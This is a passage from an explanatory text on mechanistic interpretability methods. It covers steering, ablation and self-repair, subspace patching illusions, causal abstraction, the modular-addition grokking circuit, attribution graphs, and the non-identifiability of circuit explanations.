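Here v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. She might find a direction for plural subjects by subtracting a layer's average activations on sentences with singular subjects from its average on sentences with plural ones. If "are" becomes steadily more likely as she increases α, she has found a way to control the verb. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, she has not yet shown that the model normally uses v to represent grammatical number. The direction may mix several concepts or affect the output through a route that the model rarely uses.

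The strength of the intervention needed to change an answer can also be informative. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) steered three language models by adding vectors to their activations as they answered questions from five datasets. They scaled each vector to the size of the activations, so α = 0.1 added a vector one tenth as long as the original. Starting at 0.01, they increased the strength in both directions until the answer changed.

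Correct answers withstood stronger pushes on average than wrong ones in all 15 combinations of model and collection. For one model answering trivia questions, the average strength was 0.15 for correct answers and 0.05 for wrong ones. But the strengths overlapped considerably, and using them to tell wrong answers from correct ones gave an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Komanduri and colleagues applied the push to the last ten layers together, partly because later layers might otherwise have recomputed the original concept.

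### Components that are enough, and components that are needed

Suppose two components of a language model, A and B, each detect plural subjects, and a signal from either is enough for the model to produce "are". The table below compares this model with one that needs both signals.

| Experiment on a plural sentence | Either signal is enough | Both signals are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | "are" | "is" |
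| Remove B | "are" | "is" |
| Remove both | "is" | "is" |
| Remove both, then restore A | "are" | "is" |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour is overdetermined. A researcher who removes one component at a time will see the behaviour persist and wrongly conclude that neither matters. In a model that needs both components, she could make the same mistake by removing both and then restoring one at a time, because neither restores the behaviour alone. She therefore needs both kinds of experiment, and sometimes she needs to remove or restore several components together. But a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, so she usually can't test them all.

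Bareinboim and colleagues define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both occurred. They define the probability of sufficiency as the chance that the outcome would have happened with the cause, given that neither occurred. In the model where either signal is enough, A's probability of necessity on plural sentences is 0, because B is always present too, and its probability of sufficiency is 1. A successful patch therefore cannot justify calling a component the only mechanism.

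### Compensation for missing parts

Removing one component of a language model may lead another to contribute more. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, while a model recalled facts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's answer with how far the score fell when they removed the layer. Some layers contributed a lot directly, but removing them lowered the score only a little.

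When an attention layer was removed from Chinchilla 7B, the rest of the model typically restored about 70% of what was lost from the answer's score. This happened partly because another attention layer compensated, and partly because certain late layers normally push down the score of the leading answer. If a layer directly added 3 points to a score, removing it would lower the score by only 0.9 points.

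This surprised McGrath and colleagues because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form. A backup need not have developed as protection against damage, though. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in models of various families and sizes when they removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They used text from the whole range of the training data, whereas earlier studies had used narrow sets of examples. Compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect.

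Part of the compensation came from a simple rescaling near the end of the network. In a simplified, invented example, a head contributes 3 units in one direction, and the rest of the network contributes 4 units at right angles to it. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The final step divides everything by this length, so the contribution from the rest of the network becomes 4/5, or 0.8. Without the head, the length is 4 and that contribution becomes 4/4, or 1. The rest of the network now has a quarter more influence, although none of its components has changed. Rushing and Nanda also traced some compensation to small sets of neurons.

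Ablating a component measures how well the network performs without it, which may differ greatly from what the component normally contributes. To measure the normal contribution, a researcher can remove the component's output from the final score while holding all later components at their original values. Answering a comparable question in medicine would require one part of a patient's body to respond as if treated and another as if untreated. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) discusses systems where an experimenter can do this by sending different versions of an input to different mechanisms. This is possible in neural networks because a researcher can overwrite each component's inputs separately.

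### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine whose design was already known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and games consoles, as it ran three video games. They then removed each of its roughly 3,500 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

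Removing a transistor had no effect in a little under half of cases and stopped all three games in about as many. The remaining transistors mattered for only one or two games. Transistors combine into general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, and a game may fail because it depends on a part that another game does not use. A neuroscientist who found similar results in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. The interventions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors did.

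Millière and Buckner accept that localised damage is hard to interpret in a system whose parts all interact, but reply that researchers have far more control over neural networks than neuroscientists have over brains, and so can edit a particular piece of information and check for a particular change. In the microprocessor study, researchers used an especially crude test, removing single transistors and checking whether a whole game would start. The study is a strong argument against inferring a component's function from such results, but a weaker one against better-designed interventions.

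### Illusions from patching part of an activation

Patching can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda examined experiments in which researchers patch only one direction in a component's activations, usually after searching for a direction that works well.

Let a and b be two perpendicular directions of length 1. Activations along a are 2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but later layers do not use this direction. Later layers respond strongly to b, but activations along b are always 0. Neither direction affects the model's choice of verb. Patching a has no effect because later layers do not use it, and patching b has no effect because there is no difference to transfer.

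Now suppose that a search finds the direction halfway between them, v = (a + b)/√2. The researcher patches this direction from a plural sentence, with activations s, into a singular one, with activations h. The difference s − h is 2a, so the patched activations are

h′ = h + [(s − h)·v]v = h + √2 v = h + a + b.

The patch has created activity along b, which later layers respond to, so the verb may change. If it does, the experiment seems to show that v carries grammatical number to the output, but the patch has activated a pathway that the model was not using. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in language models, in tasks involving repeated names and factual recall.

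Patching the whole component is a useful check. In the example, this would change only the activity along a, so the verb would stay the same. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has almost none, the researcher should suspect an illusion.

In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even sensible explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. They still credited the examples with advancing the field. The calculation above shows that such a patch can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that every patch with these features is wrong.

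### Localisation and editing

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit the model when that fact changes. The study used causal tracing, a form of patching. A researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of, say, a landmark's name, so that the model can no longer complete a sentence about the landmark. She then restores the original activations at one layer at a time to see which layers bring the answer back.

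Earlier work had used causal tracing results to justify editing weights in certain middle layers. Hase and colleagues found that tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one of the task variations they tried, and even there the choice of layer predicted success much better.

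The two procedures test different things, which may explain Hase and colleagues' result. Tracing identifies activations that can restore an answer after the input has been damaged. An edit makes a layer produce a new answer, and it can work wherever that answer is strong enough to override the old one, even if the old one came from a different layer. The result undermines the use of tracing to choose where to edit, but it doesn't show that tracing located the wrong activations.

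Localisation may be more helpful when it identifies components with a known intermediate role, rather than finding components by their effect on the output. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They found that edits to components that look up facts about a subject, such as which sport an athlete plays, held up better than edits to components found by output effect when they asked for the facts in other formats. This is a stricter test of an edit, since Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edited models can return to their old answers when the question is rephrased.

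### Tests with more specific predictions

A good intervention should produce the particular change that a hypothesis predicts. Suppose a researcher thinks that one component of a model carries the 1 in column addition. In 27 + 15, the units add to 12, so there is a 1 to carry. In 21 + 15, there is nothing to carry, and the answer is 36. She patches the component's activations from the first sum into the second. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 46, with one extra ten and the same units. Many kinds of damage could make the model answer incorrectly, but few would produce this mistake across hundreds of sums.

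Causal abstraction generalises this method. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the researcher writes down a simple causal model, such as the steps of column addition, and matches each of its variables to a group of activations in the network. She then changes a variable in the model, makes the corresponding change to the activations, and checks whether the results correspond.

One partly successful intervention used models that read instructions for emptying beakers. Researchers combined the activations from two texts, each of which described emptying a different beaker, to represent a situation in which both were empty. Neither text described that situation, but the model's continuations were consistent with it more often than when the model worked from either text alone. The match was imperfect. The same method failed in a comparable network with random weights, which suggests that the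 intervention had not simply supplied the answer itself.

Othello-GPT gives clearer evidence. Researchers trained this network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Probes could read the state of every square from its activations, most simply when each square was classed as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When the researchers altered the activations so that an empty square appeared occupied, the network changed its predictions to moves that suited the altered board. Deeper versions of the network used this representation in their middle layers, but shallow versions did not use it to predict moves.

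## What counts as knowing a mechanism

The experiments on Othello-GPT showed that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. They did not show how it builds that representation from a list of earlier moves, or how it computes a legal move from the representation. A researcher who could explain both steps would know the network's mechanism.

### Parts, activities and organisation

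Much philosophical work on mechanisms starts from biology. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. One of its examples is how a nerve cell signals to its neighbour. The cell releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the neighbouring cell and change its electrical state. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, drifting and binding. The organisation includes the short distance between the cells and the order of the steps.

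Machamer and colleagues stress activities because a list of parts does not explain how anything happens. As they put it, pneumonia goes away because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin as such. They also require continuity. In a mechanism A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can explain leaves a gap in the explanation.

They wrote only about neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether the account suits other fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists their definition among the three most commonly cited, and notes that philosophers have generally not tried to state necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. In a neural network, the entities might be neurons or directions in the activations, and the activities are computations such as adding, comparing and copying.

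Knowing a mechanism requires more than a list of intervention effects. Suppose a researcher disables each of a bracket classifier's 20 parts in turn. She finds that the network accepts "((" without part 7 and ")(" without part 12, but rejects "))" in both cases. She cannot tell from these results whether the network would accept "))" with both parts disabled.

Now suppose she learns that the network keeps the running tally, with part 7 checking its final value and part 12 checking that it never falls below zero. The string "))" fails both checks, so if she disables either one, the other still rejects it. If she makes both parts always signal success, the network should accept "))" and every other string. She can work this out before trying it, because she knows what the parts do and how they are connected.

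### Definitions for neural networks

Researchers disagree about how much of a network's computation a mechanistic explanation has to cover. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a narrow sense of "mechanistic" that requires a causal account of at least some of the steps between input and output. They also report a stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output.

Induction heads meet the narrow definition but not the strict one. These are attention heads that help a language model continue a pattern such as "ABABA". At the final "A", they attend to the "B" that followed an earlier "A". A complete account would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Machamer and colleagues would call these gaps missing arrows. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the strict definition excludes most early work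 in the field and that few researchers have adopted it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions. The explanation must be:

- model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger software system around it;
- ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
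- causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process step by step without unexplained gaps;
- falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against it.

The condition about gaps makes this definition nearly as demanding as the strict one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a drawback of the condition about the model. People mostly deal with whole systems, whose behaviour can depend on their software as well as their network. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model in different harnesses, so an account of the network alone could not explain the difference.

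Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, you can check whether a string of brackets is balanced by keeping a running tally of unclosed brackets or by repeatedly deleting "()" pairs, and both methods always give the same answer. If a network keeps a tally, both methods are behaviourally faithful explanations of it, but only the tally is explanatorily faithful.

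Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more concerned with scope. They argue that no number of explanations of single decisions adds up to an understanding of how the whole system works. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when it had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. An attribution map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

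Kästner and Crook's example of a worked-out mechanism is a curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in the image classifier InceptionV1. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. This one spans five layers and about 50,000 weights. Its early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. The researchers used artificial images to check that the neurons respond to curves in general and not to a few familiar curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan, and its neurons responded much like the originals.

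Rebuilding the circuit is a demanding test, because someone who does not know what a part does cannot choose its weights. But curve detection is a small share of what InceptionV1 does. The example supports Kästner and Crook's claim that researchers can find mechanisms in trained networks, but it gives much less support to the hope of understanding a whole system.

### Causal abstraction

In one sense, engineers with a network's weights know every causal fact about it, since they can list each multiplication and addition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) start from this point in *Causal Abstraction*, but such a list doesn't help anyone understand the network, so they ask when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of the arithmetic. Scientists face the same problem with the weather, which they describe using a few large-scale quantities instead of the motion of every molecule.

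Causal abstraction compares changes to an algorithm with matching changes to the network it is meant to describe. The usual change is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives one variable the value it has for the source. She then runs the network on the base, replacing the matching activations with those from the source. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the two outputs agree. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method using a small network that does addition.

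Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that produce the same output:

IIA = (swaps where the algorithm and the network agree)/(swaps tried).

A small invented example is a set of networks that add three numbers, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The eight possible inputs give 64 ways to choose a base and a source. After the source's S replaces the base's, the algorithm outputs x′ + y′ + z, where x′ and y′ come from the source and z comes from the base.

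| What the paired activation really holds | Network's output after the swap | Swaps that agree | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | x′ + y′ + z | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| x alone (the network adds y + z elsewhere) | x′ + y + z | 32 of 64 | 50% |
| Something the network ignores | x + y + z | 24 of 64 | 37.5% |

All three networks add perfectly, so they would get the same score on a benchmark. Suppose we run them on the base input 1 + 0 + 1, but replace the value in the place where the algorithm stores x + y, the sum of the first two numbers, with the value from the source input 1 + 1 + 0. The algorithm should then output (1 + 1) + 1 = 3. The network that holds only x in that place outputs 2, which shows that it adds the numbers in a different order.

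The last row shows why an IIA score needs a baseline. An activation that the network ignores still scores 37.5%, because the two inputs often have the same value of x + y. An IIA of 50% is therefore only 12.5 percentage points above the score of an activation that plays no role.

In real networks, a variable may lie along a direction spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often use distributed alignment search, which adjusts a set of directions until swapping activations along them between inputs gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a language model. Because the directions are chosen to fit the algorithm, the researcher should measure accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

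There are also far too many pairs to test them all, so in practice researchers estimate the accuracy from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes an "anytime-valid" evaluation, meaning one whose statistical guarantees hold even if the researcher looks at the results as they come in and decides when to stop.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network does modular addition, addition that wraps around. On a clock, four hours after ten is two, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Their network, a one-layer transformer, took two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder of their sum when divided by 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

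The network treats numbers as angles. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the idea as representing numbers by rotations and then combining the rotations. The same method is easier to follow with a remainder on division by 5. Each number is then a fifth of a turn, or 72°, further around a circle than the one before. To add a = 3 and b = 4, the network takes these steps:

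1. It converts 3 and 4 into the cosines and sines of 216° and 288°. The embeddings do this.
2. It combines them using the standard identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β. The results are −0.81 and 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144°. That is the angle for 2.
3. It gives each candidate answer c a score, which is highest when the angle for c matches the angle it has computed.

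If p is the number of possible answers and k is the number of turns that the p numbers make around the circle, the score is

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

With p = 5 and k = 1, the scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The correct answer is 2, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

A single circle works less well with 113 numbers, because some wrong answer always lands very close to the right one. At k = 14, for example, a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up their scores. Nanda and colleagues found that it relied on five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they called its key frequencies. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the candidate that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

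### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues began with a correlation, which they treated as only suggestive. Activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased, and the embeddings had significant waves at only six frequencies, five of which mattered in later parts of the network.

They then checked the individual steps. The account implies that the network's main layer of 512 neurons should contain the cosine and sine of the combined angle at each of the five key frequencies, ten quantities in all. They used the weights to find the ten directions that the output depends on, and compared the activations along each with the predicted wave. The predictions explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. A weighted sum of the five scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a simple formula with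 one frequency.

Finally, they altered the network and measured its loss, a penalty that shrinks as the network gives the correct answer a higher probability. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability produces a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
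| Keep only the key frequencies in the outputs | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The network does worse than guessing when the ten directions are removed, and slightly better than the intact network when only those directions are kept. The remaining activity was therefore not helping, but it was part of the network, so the account describes a simpler network than the real one.

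The account also let Nanda and colleagues track changes during training that did not show up in test scores. Networks like this one often "grok", meaning that they answer the training questions perfectly early on, fail on new questions for a long time, and then improve suddenly. This network improved after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it would do with only its key frequencies, and how well it would do on the training questions without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using these frequencies. It then gradually built the circular method until about pass 9,400, while its test results stayed flat. The results improved only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

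Later work extended the account to other networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that several apparently different solutions to the task follow one abstract algorithm. They calculated how many frequencies a network needs if the frequencies are random. With 113 possible answers, their formula implies that six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score. Because the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, they predicted that the number networks learn would grow the same way, and it did across a wide range of sizes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric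 method in a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images.

### Standards for a circuit

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues judged a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let F(M) be the whole model's performance on a task, and F(C) its performance when the researcher neutralises everything outside the circuit C.

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit can do the task alone.
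- Completeness: for any group K of the circuit's components, removing K has about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model.
- Minimality: every component in the circuit matters, at least once some of the others are gone.

Faithfulness is not enough, because a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. In the earlier model, either of two components, A or B, can produce "are" on its own. A circuit that contains only A is faithful because it still produces "are". But it is incomplete, because if the researcher removes A, the circuit fails while the whole model still produces "are" using B. Adding B to the circuit fixes this, and B passes the test of minimality because it matters once A is removed. A component that the model never uses would fail that test.

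Researchers cannot fully check the completeness of a large circuit, because even 26 components form about 67 million groups. They test a sample instead and may miss the group that matters. These tests also compare performance, so in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms they test behavioural faithfulness. Showing that the intermediate steps also match requires interchange interventions or similar evidence.

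A good account should also correctly predict results that were not used to build it, much as Douglas requires of scientific explanations. If the modular-addition network works with angles, moving its representation of *a* forward by one step on all five circles should raise its answer by one. An account that only labels the important components gives no reason to expect this.

Nanda and colleagues' account does well by all of these standards. The key frequencies are enough for the task, removing any one of them significantly worsens performance, and little useful computation seems to happen elsewhere. The account is not fully complete, because 79 neurons did not fit the simple formulas closely. It also took a great deal of manual work on a one-layer network with one task, for which the researchers could check every possible input.

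### Mechanisms in large language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for part of the model's computation, built from sparse features like those of an autoencoder. For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, in which points are features and arrows are contributions. They removed weak contributions and grouped similar features to make the graph readable.

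In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for capitals to get "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and it answered "Sacramento", as the proposed mechanism predicts. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

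The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute does not reproduce the model's activations exactly, so the graphs include error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attends to one word and not another. Each graph covers one prompt, so it does not show that the model handles other prompts the same way.

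By the standards for circuits, these results are strongest on new predictions and weakest on completeness. They have the kind of gaps that, under the strict definition, a mechanism cannot have.

Other researchers begin with a candidate algorithm and test it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama, a family of language models from Meta, reasons about things that repeat in cycles, such as months. It reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition, rather than rotating around a circle of 12 months as the modular-addition networks would suggest. On that account, to find the month six months after October, the model would first compute 10 + 6 = 16 and then work out that the answer is April. The paper uses distributed alignment search to locate the algorithm's variables, and interchange interventions to test them. It warns against assuming that a large model uses a mechanism just because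 a small network trained on a similar task does.

### Whether a compact mechanism has to exist

Researchers may fail to find a simple mechanism because there isn't one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression: an explanation should be much shorter than the data it accounts for, and random data have no shorter description. Such data are common. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much. A network that has memorised a long list of random answers has no compact rule to discover.

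Networks also memorise answers when a simple rule is available. Early in training, the modular-addition network answered about 3,800 training questions correctly without using the circular method. A researcher who studied it then could have looked for that method and not found it. A large language model may contain many memorised facts and narrow rules of thumb alongside more general procedures.

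Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that a network which succeeds on new inputs must have learned some regularity, since memorised answers would not help with those inputs. This is a good reason to expect structure in such networks, but the structure may still be very large. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A description one hundredth as long would still contain 1.75 billion numbers, too many for anyone to understand by reading them.

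Kästner and Crook answer that researchers do not need to describe every weight. The same pattern may occur many times in a network, as with InceptionV1's families of similar neurons, and an abstract description of what the parts do is often enough. They also think that findings about one model may carry over to others. This reply works well for particular behaviours, but whether it works for a whole language model is an empirical question that success on a quarter of prompts does not settle.

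Researchers can also mistake a compact mechanism for a complicated one. Earlier studies of networks that perform modular multiplication found waves at all frequencies, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the apparent complexity came from analysing the networks with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out. The networks were turning multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

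Remainders on division by 5 illustrate the trick. The powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ leave remainders of 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the logarithms of 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, add their logarithms to get 3 + 2 = 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so a logarithm of 5 is equivalent to a logarithm of 1, which belongs to the number 2. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2. A failed search for a simple mechanism is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But multiplication was a favourable case, because mathematicians already knew a compact rule for it, whereas nobody knows one for writing a good reply to a letter.

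A model's mechanisms may also be compact but use concepts that people cannot grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" holds that people could understand all or most of what is important in such a model, given good enough explanations and tools. They present this as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented new concepts to describe unfamiliar things. The history of science gives this view some support, but it mostly records the cases in which scientists succeeded.

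How short an explanation can be also depends on how much it has to explain. Five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the modular-addition network's outputs, and accounting for the rest would take a much longer description. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour slightly may be content to leave out the last 5%, but someone who has to guarantee that the model will never give a certain kind of answer cannot ignore it, because it may contain the rare exceptions.

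## Rival mechanisms and claims that exceed their evidence

Two researchers can study the same network carefully and propose different mechanisms for the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because the circuit researchers report for a language model's behaviour can depend on how they did the analysis. If both mechanisms pass the usual tests, those tests give no reason to prefer either.

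### Identifiability and equivalence classes

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions fix it uniquely, or up to a stated set of equivalents. In statistics, a model with an unknown parameter θ is identifiable if

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′,

where P_θ gives the probability of each possible observation when the parameter is θ. In other words, different values of the parameter must lead to different patterns in the data. The epidemic model failed this condition in its early days, because growth then depended only on β − 1/D. Every pair of values with the same difference fits the early case counts equally well. These pairs form an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart. More early case counts would give a better estimate of the difference, but they would never separate β from D.

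Whether two hypotheses are equivalent depends on which tests an investigator can run. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet distinguishes them. Similarly, a researcher cannot learn which activations go with sentiment alone if sentiment and topic always change together in her texts. She needs texts in which one changes without the other.

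Some equivalences are harmless. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of autoencoder that can recover concepts, though not their order or scale, if its training texts vary in the right ways. It doesn't matter whether sentiment comes first or second in a list of features. But if one explanation implies that a part is essential and another implies that the network ignores it, the difference matters to anyone who wants to change the network.

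*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to explanations of networks. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if somebody set a certain activation to 5. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher chooses the questions, the explanations she will consider and the measure D. The task is identifiable if exactly one of those explanations has the lowest error, apart from equivalents that she has agreed to accept.

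Interchange-intervention accuracy equals 1 − L(e) when the questions are interchange interventions and each answer is either right or wrong. A high score therefore means that one proposed algorithm has a low error, but an untested, incompatible algorithm may have an error just as low.

### Two sources of rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces rival explanations to two sources. One, underspecification, mainly affects predictive methods such as probes, attribution maps and sparse autoencoders. Tiwari and colleagues' refitted probes, for example, were about equally accurate but relied on different features.

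Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods, because a network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The paper analyses a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A researcher proposes a circuit by keeping some of the parts and fixing the others at 0. If X is 1 half of the time, each possible circuit gives the wrong output this often:

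| Parts in the circuit | No alteration | Researcher sets A to 1 | Researcher sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When nothing is altered, three of the four circuits always give the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no preference that treats these interchangeable parts alike can break it. Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 every time, but the circuit with only B implies that the output will still follow X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. Only the circuit with both parts gives the right output in all three columns.

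The two sources therefore call for different remedies. A researcher can reduce underspecification by restricting the explanations she accepts, for instance by allowing only simple probes. She can reduce overdetermination by testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

Rival explanations are only one of four ways in which an interpretability result can fail, according to the paper:

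- Estimation error: the result would change with other data, random seeds or settings, or the researcher has run many tests without correcting for their number.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another, such as measuring decodability and concluding that the network computes the property.

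The sentiment results for the randomised BERT combined estimation error with a mismatch. Larger samples and statistical corrections help with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatches, but none of these methods removes non-identifiability. In the example with A and B, a researcher could run the unaltered network a million times and still have three circuits that fit perfectly.

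The effect of removing a component has one correct value for a given set of inputs, but knowing that value does not settle whether the mechanism lies in that component alone.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

In large networks, researchers rarely know how many rivals a proposed mechanism has. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by studying logical functions and networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They tried both main strategies for finding mechanisms. First, they looked for circuits that reproduced the behaviour and then interpreted the parts. They also started with possible algorithms and searched the network for activations that matched the algorithms' variables.

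Both strategies produced rival explanations. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could reach 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, and one algorithm could match several different sets of directions in the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many incompatible circuits remained even after the researchers required faithfulness and minimality, and that random networks also had such explanations.

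One circuit can have two interpretations, as in the bracket classifier with a running tally. One part outputs 1 if the tally ends at zero, another outputs 1 if the tally never falls below zero, and a final part combines the two outputs. Valid training strings produce (1, 1), and invalid ones produce either (0, 1), as "((" does, or (0, 0), as "))" does. The combination (1, 0) never occurs because the training data contains no strings like ")(". The final part might require both outputs to be 1, or it might copy only the first. Both descriptions fit every training string. If ten parts of a larger circuit each had two such descriptions, the whole circuit would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

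An interchange intervention can determine whether the final part uses the second signal, and it does not require the input ")(". The researcher runs the network on "))" but replaces the first signal with its value from "()". The final part now receives (1, 0). If the network outputs "valid", the final part does not use the second signal.

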